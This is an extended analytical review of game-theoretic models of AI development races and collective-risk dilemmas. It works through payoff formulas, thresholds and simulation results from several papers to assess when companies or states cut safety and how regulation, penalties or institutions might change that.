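Han and colleagues mention that a disaster might affect society as a whole, but γ covers only the other racers. In *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development*, they say that rules for short races should balance the speed of innovation against the risk of "negative externalities", meaning harm to people who have no part in the decision. The payoffs behind the three zones do not include such harm.

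It is easy to add, although the following is a calculation made here from their payoffs and not a result of theirs. Call a team's payoff when both teams are safe v. Suppose that every unsafe team that fails causes outsiders a loss of e × v, measured per round like the payoffs. An unsafe team then contributes (1 − p)s·v to its own welfare and, on average, takes p·e·v from outsiders. Safe development is better for society when

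1 > (1 − p)s − p·e, or p > (s − 1)/(s + e).

With e = 0, this is the original joint-interest line. The table shows how quickly it falls.

| Speed advantage (s) | No harm to outsiders | e = 1 | e = 10 | e = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1.5 | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.005 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.02 |

The loss to outsiders does not change the racers' behaviour, because it does not enter any team's payoff. With s = 1.5 and e = 10, two teams still end up unsafe at any p below 0.78, but society now prefers safety from p = 0.04 upwards. With five teams, the range where teams are unsafe but society prefers safety is from p = 0.04 to p = 0.94.

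This removes most of the support for the claim that regulation harms welfare in the innovation zone. At p = 0.1, the expected loss to outsiders exceeds the 35 per cent that an unsafe team gains over a safe one once the harm to outsiders from a failure is more than 3.5 times a safe team's payoff. The case for encouraging risk in a long race is even weaker. In the upside-down prisoner's dilemma above, it fails once that harm is greater than a safe team's payoff. The Conversation's *AI developers often ignore safety in the pursuit of a breakthrough* told general readers that reluctance to regulate AI might be justified. With these payoffs, it would be justified only if the risk were very low or accidents mostly hurt the teams responsible.

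Outsiders can also gain from speed. When a drug arrives early, for example, patients may gain far more than the company earns. If successful development is worth nine times as much to outsiders as to the racers, and e is still 10, the line rises from 0.04 back to 0.20. So an innovation zone can still exist for a technology with large public benefits and contained accidents. But to know whether it exists, someone has to estimate those benefits and losses, which can't be worked out from the racers' own profits.

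Between 0.04 and 0.33, neither trust nor an agreement among the teams would close this gap, because they would be worse off if they were all safe. They would choose differently only if something made the outsiders' loss matter to them.

### Unequal racers

The last condition to relax is that all racers are alike. Cimpeanu and colleagues mainly study inequality in the number of rivals each player has. In their main simulations, the speeds, costs and prizes are the same for everyone. Each player runs a separate two-team race against each of its neighbours in the network and adds up the payoffs. Each player is either always safe or always unsafe.

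The unequal networks have 1,000 players with an average of about four links each. Cimpeanu and colleagues build them by adding players one at a time, and players who already have many links tend to attract more. This produces a few hubs with many rivals. Results were safest in the version where a player's rivals are also often one another's rivals.

The payoffs suggest why hubs help. Suppose a hub has 60 rivals, s is 1.5 and p is 0.5. At first the hub earns most by being unsafe. But because it collects 60 payoffs, it earns far more than its small rivals, and they start to copy it. Once they all copy it, a safe hub earns 60 × 51 = 3,060 per round and an unsafe hub about 2,295. Since its rivals end up acting as it does, a hub does best in the long run with the conduct that earns more when everyone adopts it.

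The advantage depends on summing each player's payoffs across its links. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each player's total by its number of links, the results were almost the same as in a population of equals. A small unsafe team with safe rivals then looks more successful than a large safe one, and the hub is no longer the obvious player to copy. So whether inequality helps would depend on whether companies imitate the rival with the largest profits or the one with the best rate of return.

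The dilemma zone remained even with payoffs added up. Hubs led the shift to safety most clearly at p = 0.65 and p = 0.78, near the top of the zone. Near the bottom, unequal networks did no better than equal ones, and Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that regulation would still be necessary there. In long races, inequality encouraged risk-taking, usually where the teams jointly preferred it but occasionally where they did not.

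Cimpeanu and colleagues also tested the effect of making some players permanently safe, starting with the best-connected and going up to a tenth of the population. At p = 0.5, in the dilemma zone, unsafe development fell sharply among the other players. At p = 0.1, in the innovation zone, it fell much more gradually. They see this as an advantage for a regulator who does not know the true risk, since a mistake would reduce the teams' innovation only a little. Speeding up these safe players or funding them heavily made only a slight further difference. In a population where everyone meets everyone, making a tenth of the players permanently safe had almost no effect on the rest.

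In a long race, placing one permanently safe player at the largest hub led the whole population of 1,000 to converge on safety in most runs. This was true even at p = 0.1, where the teams would have earned more by taking risks, so a hub can spread a badly chosen rule as easily as a good one.

These results are harder to apply to a few companies competing for a single prize. If every company competes with every other, all have the same number of links, so there are no hubs. A hub in the simulation also shares a separate prize with each of its 60 rivals, so it loses one prize out of 60 if one rival is unsafe. If all 61 teams raced for the same prize, a single unsafe team could take the whole prize, and the N-team condition would put the compliance line above 0.99.

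## Economic and strategic models of a race that could end in catastrophe

In the race that Han and colleagues model, a disaster can at worst wipe out a team's gains. But in most models of a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do, one team's failure hurts every racer and can leave them all worse off than if nobody had built anything. In some of these models, racers hold back if that danger is large enough, but in others they don't.

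### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to superintelligence is a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an August 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, uses a small game to challenge the prisoner's dilemma model, which people who think a pause in AI development is hopeless often use to describe the race.

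In the post's game, two sides each decide whether to pause or build. If both pause, both get 0. If only one builds, it loses control of its system with probability q, and both sides suffer a catastrophe worth −dW. Otherwise, it gains W and the other side loses W. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first, so the expected gains and losses from the race cancel out, leaving only the risk of catastrophe. The post assumes that only the first system to arrive matters, so two builders are no more dangerous than one. In units of W, the payoffs are as follows.

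| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −(1 − q) − dq |
| Build | (1 − q) − dq | −dq |

A side that expects its rival to pause does better by pausing too when 0 > (1 − q) − dq, which rearranges to q > 1/(1 + d). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good (d = 9), the threshold is a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it. Hunter Ash, one of the writers the post argues against, claimed that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 per cent. By this formula, that is true only if d is less than 1, meaning that a catastrophe is less bad than winning is good.

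The line does not depend on how bad it would be to lose to the rival, because a side doesn't lose to its rival if both pause or if it builds alone. The post treats this as an answer to the fear of being left behind, but it is only half an answer. In the right-hand column, building beats pausing by 1 − q, so mutual building stays stable at any q below 1. Comparing the row totals gives the line above which pausing is risk-dominant:

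−(1 − q) − dq > (1 − q) − 2dq

This simplifies to dq > 2(1 − q), or q > 2/(2 + d), which is 18 per cent for d = 9. The fear of losing affects this threshold, but not the first. If losing were five times as bad as winning is good, the first threshold would stay at 10 per cent and the second would rise to 31 per cent.

With the same payoffs, pausing is the better choice when a side thinks the probability that its rival will pause is above (1 − q)/(dq). If d = 9, a side that estimates the danger at 12 per cent has to be at least 81 per cent sure that its rival will pause. At a danger of 30 per cent, 26 per cent is enough.

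A rival could build in secret, which is the usual reason for doubting that anyone could be that sure. The post quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 expected any arms-control agreement in a close race to be extremely unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Ash adds that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and so keep the means to retaliate. He argues that building AGI is the same act as firing it, so a side that has paused has nothing to retaliate with. The post accepts that verification is the hard part. It denies only that each side would want to cheat if it were certain the other would not.

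Disagreement about the danger, q, is harder to deal with. Suppose one side puts it at 5 per cent and the other at 30 per cent, again with d = 9. The first side expects to gain 0.5W by building alone, so it will build whatever the other side does. The second side then expects to lose 3.4W if it pauses and 2.7W if it builds too, so it builds, although it believes that both sides are heading for a large loss. Inspectors cannot check a government's private estimate of the risk in the way they can look for a hidden data centre.

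The two sides may also disagree about d. Readers of the post pointed out that the winner might control the whole future, or live far longer because of what the system discovers. If that made winning as good as a catastrophe is bad (d = 1), the threshold would rise from 10 per cent to 50. According to the post, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have both put the danger at 10 per cent or more, which is enough for a stag hunt at d = 9 but may not be at d = 1.

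*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the research organisation RAND, reaches a similar result with a game in which neither player can stop. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace, and one of them is certain to build AGI. The first to build it receives a payoff of A and the other receives B. If only one country accelerates, the slower one comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

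Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 1/2 to 1 − x, which is worth (1/2 − x)(A − B). If A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.3, the gain is 16. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma when c is below 16 and a coordination game when c is above 16. Mutual acceleration is stable however large c is, because a country whose rival has accelerated incurs c whether or not it accelerates too.

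Abraham and colleagues also let the game run for many rounds, with interim income in each round until AGI arrives. This can make cooperation possible even when a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 10 in the example and AGI has a one in ten chance of arriving in any round, the normal pace only has to earn 0.67 more per round than accelerating alone for cooperation to hold. But their result assumes that both countries see the same risks and rewards, and they think cooperation would need a shared assessment of the danger and a way to verify commitments.

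### The number of teams and what they know

These games specify the danger in advance and are used to study whether anyone will risk it. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its performance is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest performance wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works rather than causing a disaster. A working system is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to everyone else, where η stands for enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

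Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and one leads by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, its rival can overtake by going just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to the rival, while staying behind is worth (1 − η)s. The rival prefers to stay behind as long as

(1 − η)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/η.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the level of enmity (Δ/η), or full safety if its lead is larger than η. With enmity at 0.9, a lead of 0.45 results in a safety level of 0.5 and a 50 per cent chance of disaster. A lead of only 0.09 raises that chance to 90 per cent.

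*Racing to the precipice* reports that extra teams and, surprisingly, information can each increase the danger. The table shows both effects, giving the chance of disaster under these payoffs when enmity is 0.9 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 3.

| Number of teams | Teams know no one's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
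| 2 | 0% | 13% | 27% |
| 5 | 33% | 46% | 51% |

A team that does not know its own strength has little idea whether cutting safety will change the result, so it cuts less. A team that knows only that it is strong can also be careful, because it is probably ahead. But when two strong teams can see that they are nearly level, both know that a small cut in safety could decide the race. Such close races are more likely with five teams, because one is usually close behind the leader.

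The effect of information depends on how much capability matters. If capabilities ranged only from 0 to 1, a team could make up for almost any gap in capability by cutting safety. Two teams would face a 65 per cent chance of disaster if each knew only its own capability and 63 per cent if each also knew the other's, so openness would be slightly safer.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the best performer always wins. In their model, a team that leads by k in performance wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−mk)), where m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0 the winner is random, and as m grows, the probability that a team with even a tiny lead wins approaches 1. At m = 6, a team with a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

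In this model, more decisive races are usually more dangerous, because sacrificing safety increases a team's chance of winning by more. Revealing capabilities can make a race safer or more dangerous, because teams compete less when they learn they are far apart but cut safety sharply when they learn they are close. The second effect outweighs the first only in very decisive races with high enmity. In one illustration, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous when m is above 6 and safer when it is below 6. A rule that made companies publish their progress could therefore reduce competition in a race decided largely by luck but intensify a close race in which small leads are decisive.

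Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War cases. The United States gave its satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union publicly launched Sputnik in October 1957, then launched its own satellite four months later. Soviet leaders also exaggerated their ballistic missile arsenal, and the Americans built missiles quickly because they thought they were far behind. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4.

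The missile case fits the model less well after that date. The United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so most of its build-up came after it knew it was ahead. Neither case measures how much safety anyone gave up, which is what the model is about.

### Dividing money between speed and safety

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that each split a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, but delays its arrival.

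In this model, dividing a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms leads each firm to put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. This agrees with the result for more racers in the model of Han and colleagues, but the firms here cut safety because they calculate that it is in their interest, not because they imitate each other.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a firm can expect to benefit from reaching AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. Dziuda explained why in a Harris School of Public Policy article (2026): a firm that stays out will still suffer if a rival causes a catastrophe, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

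Suppose, for illustration, that a safe success is worth 10 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm, and competition has pushed the chance of catastrophe to 60 per cent. The winner can expect 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 20 = −8. If a firm drops out and an equally careless rival builds AGI instead, it can expect −12. All the firms would prefer a world without AGI, which is worth 0, but no single firm can bring that about by leaving. If the chance of catastrophe were 20 per cent, the winner could expect a gain of 4.

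Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but its effect on the chance of catastrophe once AGI arrives depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. Extra resources can make AGI safer when there are few firms, because each can invest in safety as well as speed, but they make it more dangerous when there are many. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry of two or three firms. Dziuda suggested combining a limit on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, but this would also increase the market power of a few large companies.

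A cautious public project can also help, according to Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, both by offering a safer route to AGI and by leading private firms to be more careful. A firm's own commitment to go slowly can help too, if its rivals believe it. Firms in this model choose how fast to go, and when one slows down, the others have less reason to hurry, so all of them can end up better off. This differs from the pause-or-build game, where a side that commits to pausing lets its rival win.

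The promise is hard to make believable when a firm can quietly move money back into speed. Bueno de Mesquita offers this as a reason AI companies might ask for regulation while spending billions on the race. A rule that binds everyone reduces the pressure to give up safety, so a company can want one for selfish reasons.

### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, writes out the logic of racing at a loss for two players who must decide when to deploy AGI. The system is worth V if it works, which has probability π. If it fails, each player loses D. Deploying costs I. If the follower gets nothing when the leader succeeds, their expected payoffs are

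leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I
follower: −(1 − π)D.

Leading is better than following when πV > I. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so it cancels out, which Tan calls the cancellation effect. The race therefore begins once V exceeds I/π, however large the loss from the catastrophe, D, is.

The leader expects a gain compared with no deployment at all only if V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. The two players together expect a gain only if V exceeds (I + 2(1 − π)D)/π, because both suffer if the system fails. The table uses I = 10 and π = 0.9.

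| Loss to each player (D) | Players race to deploy when V is above | The leader expects a gain when V is above | Both together expect a gain when V is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 11 | 122 | 233 |
| 2,000 | 11 | 233 | 456 |

In the first row, a player will deploy a system worth between 11 and 122 despite expecting to lose by doing so. Tan calls this range the suicide region. A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the leader's break-even point without changing the point where the race begins.

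Tan uses this result to argue that a small disaster, a "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself. If the players learned from it that D was 2,000 and not 1,000, they would still race at 11. The disaster would have an effect if they also learned that the system was less reliable than they had thought. If π fell from 0.9 to 0.5, the race would begin at 20 instead of 11. But the leader's break-even point would rise from 122 to 1,020, so the players would be racing at a loss over a far wider range.

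A warning can even speed up the race if each player thinks it is safer than the other. A player that puts its own probability of success at 0.9 and its rival's at 0.89 has an extra incentive to go first, worth 0.01 × D. When D is 1,000, this incentive is 10, which cancels the whole cost of deployment. The player would then deploy a system of almost any value to stop a rival it considers slightly less safe from deploying first. Tan accepts that a warning shot could work if it were severe enough to bring in rules that change the payoffs.

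One such rule would make whoever deploys an unsafe system pay a penalty. The leader's own loss does not restrain it, since it would suffer the same loss if its rival deployed, but it would pay the penalty only if it deployed itself. Tan finds that the penalty has to be 2D, to stand in for the losses of both players, if it is to delay deployment until the two together can expect a gain. A penalty of D would be enough to stop the leader from deploying at an expected loss to itself.

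Nobody could pay twice the cost of global ruin, as Tan concedes, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to collect the penalty. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money beforehand and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. The formula behind the 2D figure does not match this proposal, because it applies the penalty only when the system fails. If forfeiture were certain, the deposit would need to be only 2(1 − π)D, which is 200 instead of 2,000 with the numbers in the first row.

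Sharing the prize makes it less bad to come second. If the follower received half the value of a successful system, neither player would have any reason to go first. In the first row, the follower's share would have to be about 48 per cent to delay deployment until it benefits the two players taken together. A player that expects to win seems unlikely to agree to give away half.

Inspections have a more mixed effect. If they show that the rival is years away, the leader can spend the time on safety without fear of being overtaken. But a player who is behind may rush out an unsafe system if inspections show that its rival is about to finish. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with a shared prize. Emery-Xu and colleagues find a similar danger in close, decisive races.

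### Whether holding back protects anyone

Abraham and colleagues find that a bad enough catastrophe makes restraint stable, while Tan finds that its size makes no difference. In both models, a player whose rival is certain to race faces the same danger whatever it does, so its choice depends only on its chance of winning. The models differ when the rival might hold back. In Abraham and colleagues' RAND game, the player would then create the danger by accelerating, which gives it a reason not to. Tan leaves this case out, arguing that the race is already under way and the rival's acceleration is the default.

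Tan compares the AGI race with a nuclear standoff, in which a side that does not strike can expect to survive. The loss from war therefore counts only against striking, whereas the loss from an AGI catastrophe is the same whether or not a side deploys, so it does not affect the decision. With I = 10, π = 0.9 and D = 1,000, a first strike would have to be worth more than 122 to be tempting, compared with 11 for deploying AGI.

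Even when the rival is certain to race, restraint can protect a player if every racer adds a danger of its own. The pause-or-build game rules this out by assuming that only the first system matters. Suppose instead that each builder has an independent chance q of causing the catastrophe, even if it finishes second. With two builders, the chance of catastrophe is then 2q − q². A side whose rival builds loses less by pausing when

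(1 − q) + dq < d(2q − q²).

Subtracting dq from both sides leaves 1 − q < dq(1 − q), so q > 1/d. For d = 9, the threshold is 11 per cent, barely above the 10 per cent at which mutual pausing first becomes stable. Above that, each side would pause whatever it expected the other to do, so neither trust nor a treaty would be necessary. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* mentions this possibility in a reply to a reader. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that adding cumulative risks to a model of the AGI race could create conditions for cooperation.

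Emery-Xu and colleagues seem to find the opposite, that states take less care when the loser's carelessness also contributes to disaster. But in their model neither state can stay out of the race, and the loser's contribution replaces part of the winner's instead of adding to it. Each state's own precautions then protect it less, because part of the danger depends on its rival. If winner and loser contribute equally, enmity is 0.9 and the states don't know their own capabilities, they choose 55 per cent of the safety they would choose if only the winner's carelessness mattered, provided they were not already at the maximum.

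A laboratory that stops working with a dangerous pathogen prevents the accidents it would have had, whatever other laboratories do. But if the first superintelligent system could block all later ones, a company that stopped would leave a rival to build the first one. Stopping would then reduce the risk of catastrophe only if the rival was more careful, or took longer to finish and used the extra time to make its system safer.

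## Models of groups that face a shared disaster

In Tan's model, holding back protects nobody, because a rival will create the same danger anyway. Many shared disasters are different, such as climate change, where one country achieves little by cutting its carbon emissions but enough countries acting together may prevent the worst damage. Evolutionary theorists study this problem with a model called the collective-risk dilemma, and some of them use it to argue that groups can organise their own protection.

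### A public good with a threshold

Each of N members starts with an endowment of 1 and either contributes a share c of it or contributes nothing. If at least M members contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone loses what they have left with probability r. Unlike the setback probability p in a race, r applies only when the group misses its target, and the disaster hits contributors and non-contributors alike.

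Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, worked out when contributing pays. A member's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the other members contribute, because it then completes the target. Suppose groups form at random from a large population in which a fraction x contributes. A member does better by contributing when

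r · C(N − 1, M − 1) · x^(M − 1) · (1 − x)^(N − M) > c

C(N − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 members out of N − 1. Everything after r on the left is the chance of being the one who completes the target. This chance is highest when x = (M − 1)/(N − 1).

In a group of six that needs three contributors, with c = 0.1, the chance that one member's contribution completes the target peaks at x = 0.4, where it is 10 × 0.16 × 0.216 = 0.346. Contributing can therefore be worthwhile only if r is above 0.1/0.346, or about 0.29. In a group of twelve that needs six, the chance peaks at 0.236, so r has to be above about 0.42.

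Both figures are well above the cost of 0.1 because members do not know who else will contribute. If three of the six members knew that they were the only contributors, each would keep 0.9 by contributing and expect 1 − r by defecting, so they would keep contributing whenever r was above 0.1. Santos and Pacheco write that rational players of a one-off game would all defect, since free riders in a mixed group always earn more than contributors. But when r is above 0.1, a member whose contribution is needed to reach the target would lose by defecting. An authority could lower the risk needed for cooperation from 0.29 to 0.10 just by naming three contributors, although each of the three would prefer that someone else be named.

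### Why cooperation needs a start

When r is high enough, contributors and free riders earn the same at two levels of contribution. The table gives both levels for c = 0.1, calculated from the condition above. Contributions grow only if they start above the lower level, and they settle at the upper one.

| Risk (r) | Six members, three needed: lower level | Upper level | Twelve members, six needed: lower level | Upper level |
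|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% | none | none |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 37% | 54% |
| 1 | 12% | 74% | 27% | 65% |

Below the lower level, most groups are so far from the target that a contribution is wasted. Contributors do worse than free riders, so members copy the free riders until nobody contributes. Above the upper level, most groups would reach the target without any one member's contribution, so some members stop contributing. A population in which nobody contributes stays that way even when disaster is certain, because one contributor cannot meet a target of two or more contributors.

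More danger can make disasters rarer. At r = 0.3, about 42 per cent of the groups of six miss their target once contributions have settled, and 13 per cent of all groups suffer the disaster. At r = 1, fewer than 5 per cent miss it, and all of those suffer the disaster. This holds only for a population that has got past the lower level; otherwise, the chance of disaster is r.

Santos and Pacheco argue that chance can move a population past this barrier. They simulated 50 players who sometimes copied the wrong person or tried something new. When the risk was high, contributors were in the majority most of the time, however many there were at the start. As in the race model of Han and colleagues, this is a long-run average, so it is a poor guide to what will happen to a group that has only one attempt.

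Group members may find it easier to start contributing if they can do so in stages. *The Evolution of Strategic Timing in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (Hilbe, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2013) finds that groups succeed more often if members can contribute over several rounds. The benefit is greatest at intermediate risk, where cooperation is possible but hard to reach, and it matters more in larger groups.

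Hua, Hui and Liu (2023), in *Evolution of conditional cooperation in collective-risk social dilemma with repeated group interactions*, let free riders pay to watch the early rounds. These watchers start contributing if the group is short of its target and the risk is at or above a set threshold. Hua and colleagues report that this allows cooperation at a risk of r = 0.25, which was too low for the group of six above. But the threshold in that example is 0.5, so the watchers never start contributing. Cooperation improves because the 0.3 they pay to watch makes free-riding less profitable. When the risk reaches the threshold, watchers who switch early enough help sustain cooperation. If they wait until the fifth round of a game that lasts five rounds on average, contributions can collapse again.

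### Small groups and uncertain targets

Santos and Pacheco conclude that several agreements among small groups may work better than one world summit. In a larger group, each member is less likely to be the one who completes the target. By their formula, a single group of 48 that needed 24 contributors could sustain cooperation only above r = 0.86.

The advantage of small groups is less clear if the number of contributors needed does not grow with the group. Santos and Pacheco also try a fixed target of two contributors and find that the share of members who contribute falls as groups get larger, but large groups also need a smaller share to reach the target. With c = 0.1 and r = 1, the share of contributors in a large population settles at about 80 per cent in groups of four and 7 per cent in groups of 48. The groups of four reach the target 97 per cent of the time, and the groups of 48 do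 so 88 per cent of the time. After contributions and losses from disasters, members keep on average 89 per cent of their endowment in the small groups and 87 per cent in the large ones.

A bigger difficulty is that each small group in the model faces its own disaster. If one group fails, its members lose everything and the other groups lose nothing. The model could describe towns that build separate flood defences, but not a technology whose failure anywhere would harm everyone. At r = 0.5, a group of six that has settled at the upper level has an 86 per cent chance of reaching its target, but eight such groups have only a 30 per cent chance of all reaching theirs.

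Groups also need to know roughly what the target is. Pacheco, Vasconcelos and Santos (2014), in *Climate change governance, cooperation and self-organization*, find that enough uncertainty about the target can turn the game into a prisoner's dilemma. In a group of eight that needs four contributors, with c = 0.1, contributing can be worthwhile when r is above 0.34. If the group might need anything from two to six contributors, each equally likely, a member's contribution has at most a one in five chance of being the one that completes the target, and r has to be above about 0.52 for contributing to be worthwhile. Competitors developing a new technology may have an even vaguer idea of how much safety work is enough.

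### Institutions that members set up themselves

When the risk is too low to make members contribute, they could pay for an institution that fines free riders. The institution is a second public good, because everyone benefits from its fines but only some members pay for it. *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons* (Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco, 2013) compared a single institution for the whole population with separate institutions for each small group.

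The simulated population had 100 players in groups of four, and each group needed three members to contribute 0.1 each. Besides contributors and free riders, there were punishers, who contributed and also paid a tax of 0.03 towards an institution. A group had a local institution if it included at least one punisher. The global institution existed only if the population had at least 25 punishers. Either kind of institution fined each free rider it covered 0.3.

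At r = 0.2, 56.6 per cent of groups reached the target with local institutions, compared with 0.05 per cent with the global one. At r = 0.5, the figures were 97.6 and 95.3 per cent. According to the formula, contributing without any institution can be worthwhile in these groups only above r = 0.225, so at r = 0.2 they depend on fines to reach the target. At r = 0.5, most groups succeed without fines.

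The global institution fails at low risk because it is hard to start and hard to keep. Punishers pay the tax for nothing until there are 25 of them. If random changes produce 25, free riders soon die out. But the institution then has nobody left to fine, so ordinary contributors, who do not pay the tax, earn more than punishers and gradually replace them. Once there are fewer than 25 punishers, free-riding returns. A local institution needs only one punisher in the group, so some groups can have an institution while others do not. Vasconcelos and colleagues add that neither kind is immune to free-riding.

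The "global institution" in the simulation is funded by volunteers and disappears when they stop paying, so this result is not evidence against an external rule. A state that could tax everyone would not have that problem. If a fine of 0.3 applied permanently, contributing would be the better choice at any level of risk, since it costs only 0.1. The simulation does suggest that a voluntary body covering a whole industry may be least stable just after it has succeeded.

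The local institutions also have unusual powers. One member can pay 0.03 and have each of three others fined 0.3, and nobody can refuse to pay or leave the group. A company has no such power over its rivals unless they have all signed an agreement that a court will enforce.

Local institutions also help in later models, but by less. Garrido, Santos and colleagues (2025), in *A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance*, modelled groups of eight in which six members had to contribute for the group to succeed and at least two were needed to found an institution. They measured how high the risk had to be for half of all groups to succeed.

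| Institution | Risk at which half the groups succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Local, fines free riders | 0.695 |
| Local, rewards contributors | 0.675 |
| Local, founders vote on fines or rewards | 0.640 |

According to the formula, cooperation in these groups can sustain itself without any institution when r is above 0.31. Most of the gap between 0.31 and 0.755 comes from the difficulty of getting cooperation started. *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons* (2021) also found that rewards did better than fines, and that local schemes were more effective than global ones at every level of risk.

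### When risk and cost respond to behaviour

In all these models, the risk r and the cost c stay fixed whatever the members do. In reality, neglect can make a danger worse, and precautions can become cheaper as more people adopt them. *Coevolutionary dynamics of cooperation, risk, and cost in collective risk games* (Wang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) lets both change. In its model, free-riding raises both the risk and the cost of contributing, contributions lower both, and a higher risk also raises the cost.

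In one modelled example, groups of eight need five contributors to reach their target. Each member has an endowment of 2, and contributing costs between 0.1 and 0.3. From some starting points, contributions settle at 70 per cent, the risk at 0.22 and the cost at its minimum, and about 81 per cent of groups then reach their target. The risk does not fall to zero because, when more than 70 per cent contribute, it drops until contributing is no longer worth the cost and some members stop. If fewer contribute, the risk rises and members start contributing again.

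From other starting points, the same population ends with nobody contributing, the risk at 1 and the cost at its maximum. Wang and colleagues find that this outcome is stable whatever the other settings. Sometimes two better outcomes are also possible, and the starting levels of contribution, risk and cost determine which of the three the population reaches. In two of the cases they examined, more starting points led to the better outcome than to the worst one.

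Universal free-riding always remains stable partly because of how the model counts costs. A contributor in a doomed group loses its whole endowment and also bears the cost of contributing, so its payoff is negative. If the contribution came out of the endowment instead, contributing would cost nothing extra at r = 1, because the member would lose that endowment anyway. The few members who happened to complete a target would gain a lot, and contributions would slowly spread. The pessimistic result therefore fits disasters that leave people with debts, or before which contributors give up something they could have enjoyed, better than it fits disasters that end everything at once.

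Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bifurcation and Multistability in a Collective-Risk Public Goods Game with Quorum-Activated Protection*, separate ordinary good behaviour from special protective work, such as running a cross-border epidemic surveillance network. Protective members pay an extra cost k. Once their number reaches a quorum of at least two, the group's risk falls by a fraction ω for everyone, free riders included. With a loss of L from the disaster, protective work pays better than ordinary contribution only when

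L · ω · (the chance of completing the quorum, weighted by the risk at that moment) > k

If almost everyone free-rides, a single protective member has practically no chance of completing the quorum, so the left-hand side is close to zero even if ω is 1. Better protection therefore cannot help the first volunteer, even if it would save many people once enough others joined. But once enough volunteers are taking part, sufficiently effective protection can make a mixture of protective members and free riders stable. A sponsor might therefore achieve more by paying the first few members until they make up the quorum than by spending the same money on improving the technology.

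### How far a race resembles this game

The threshold game describes some parts of a technology race well. Testing methods and incident reports can protect every competitor, one company may be unable to produce enough of them alone, and a disaster can ruin careful companies too. Unlike in Tan's model, the size of the danger affects what companies do if each company's effort might decide whether the group reaches the threshold.

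But a free rider in this game only saves the cost of contributing, whereas a team that cuts corners in a race may also win the prize. Suppose that free-riding brings each member an average competitive advantage worth 0.2 of its endowment. The gain from contributing then has to exceed 0.3 instead of 0.1, so in the group of six, r would have to be above 0.87 instead of 0.29. If the advantage were worth 0.25, the gain would have to exceed 0.35, which is more than the highest possible chance that a member's contribution completes the target, so members would not contribute even if missing the target made disaster certain.

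The game also assumes that the group can tolerate some free riders, since only three of its six members have to contribute. With a dangerous technology, one careless company may be enough to cause a disaster. If all six had to contribute, contributing could be worthwhile at any r above 0.1, and nobody would be tempted to free-ride on the other five. The difficulty would be trusting the others to contribute. At r = 0.5, contributions would grow only if at least 72 per cent of the population already contributed, compared with 20 per cent when three contributors are enough. If the group had twelve members and all had to contribute, that threshold would be 86 per cent.

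Cooperation can depend heavily on whether one lapse is as bad as many. Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues (2016), in *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?*, find that the way risk falls as contributions rise can strongly affect whether cooperation is possible at all. Chen, Szolnoki and Perc (2012), in *Averting group failures in collective-risk social dilemmas*, simulated groups of five on a grid, with a target so high that a single free rider was enough to miss it. Free-riding took over when one free rider made disaster almost certain, just as five would, but contributors took over when one free rider meant a 38 per cent risk and five meant almost certain disaster. In the second case, having fewer free riders lowered the risk even if the group missed its target, so groups could improve step by step.

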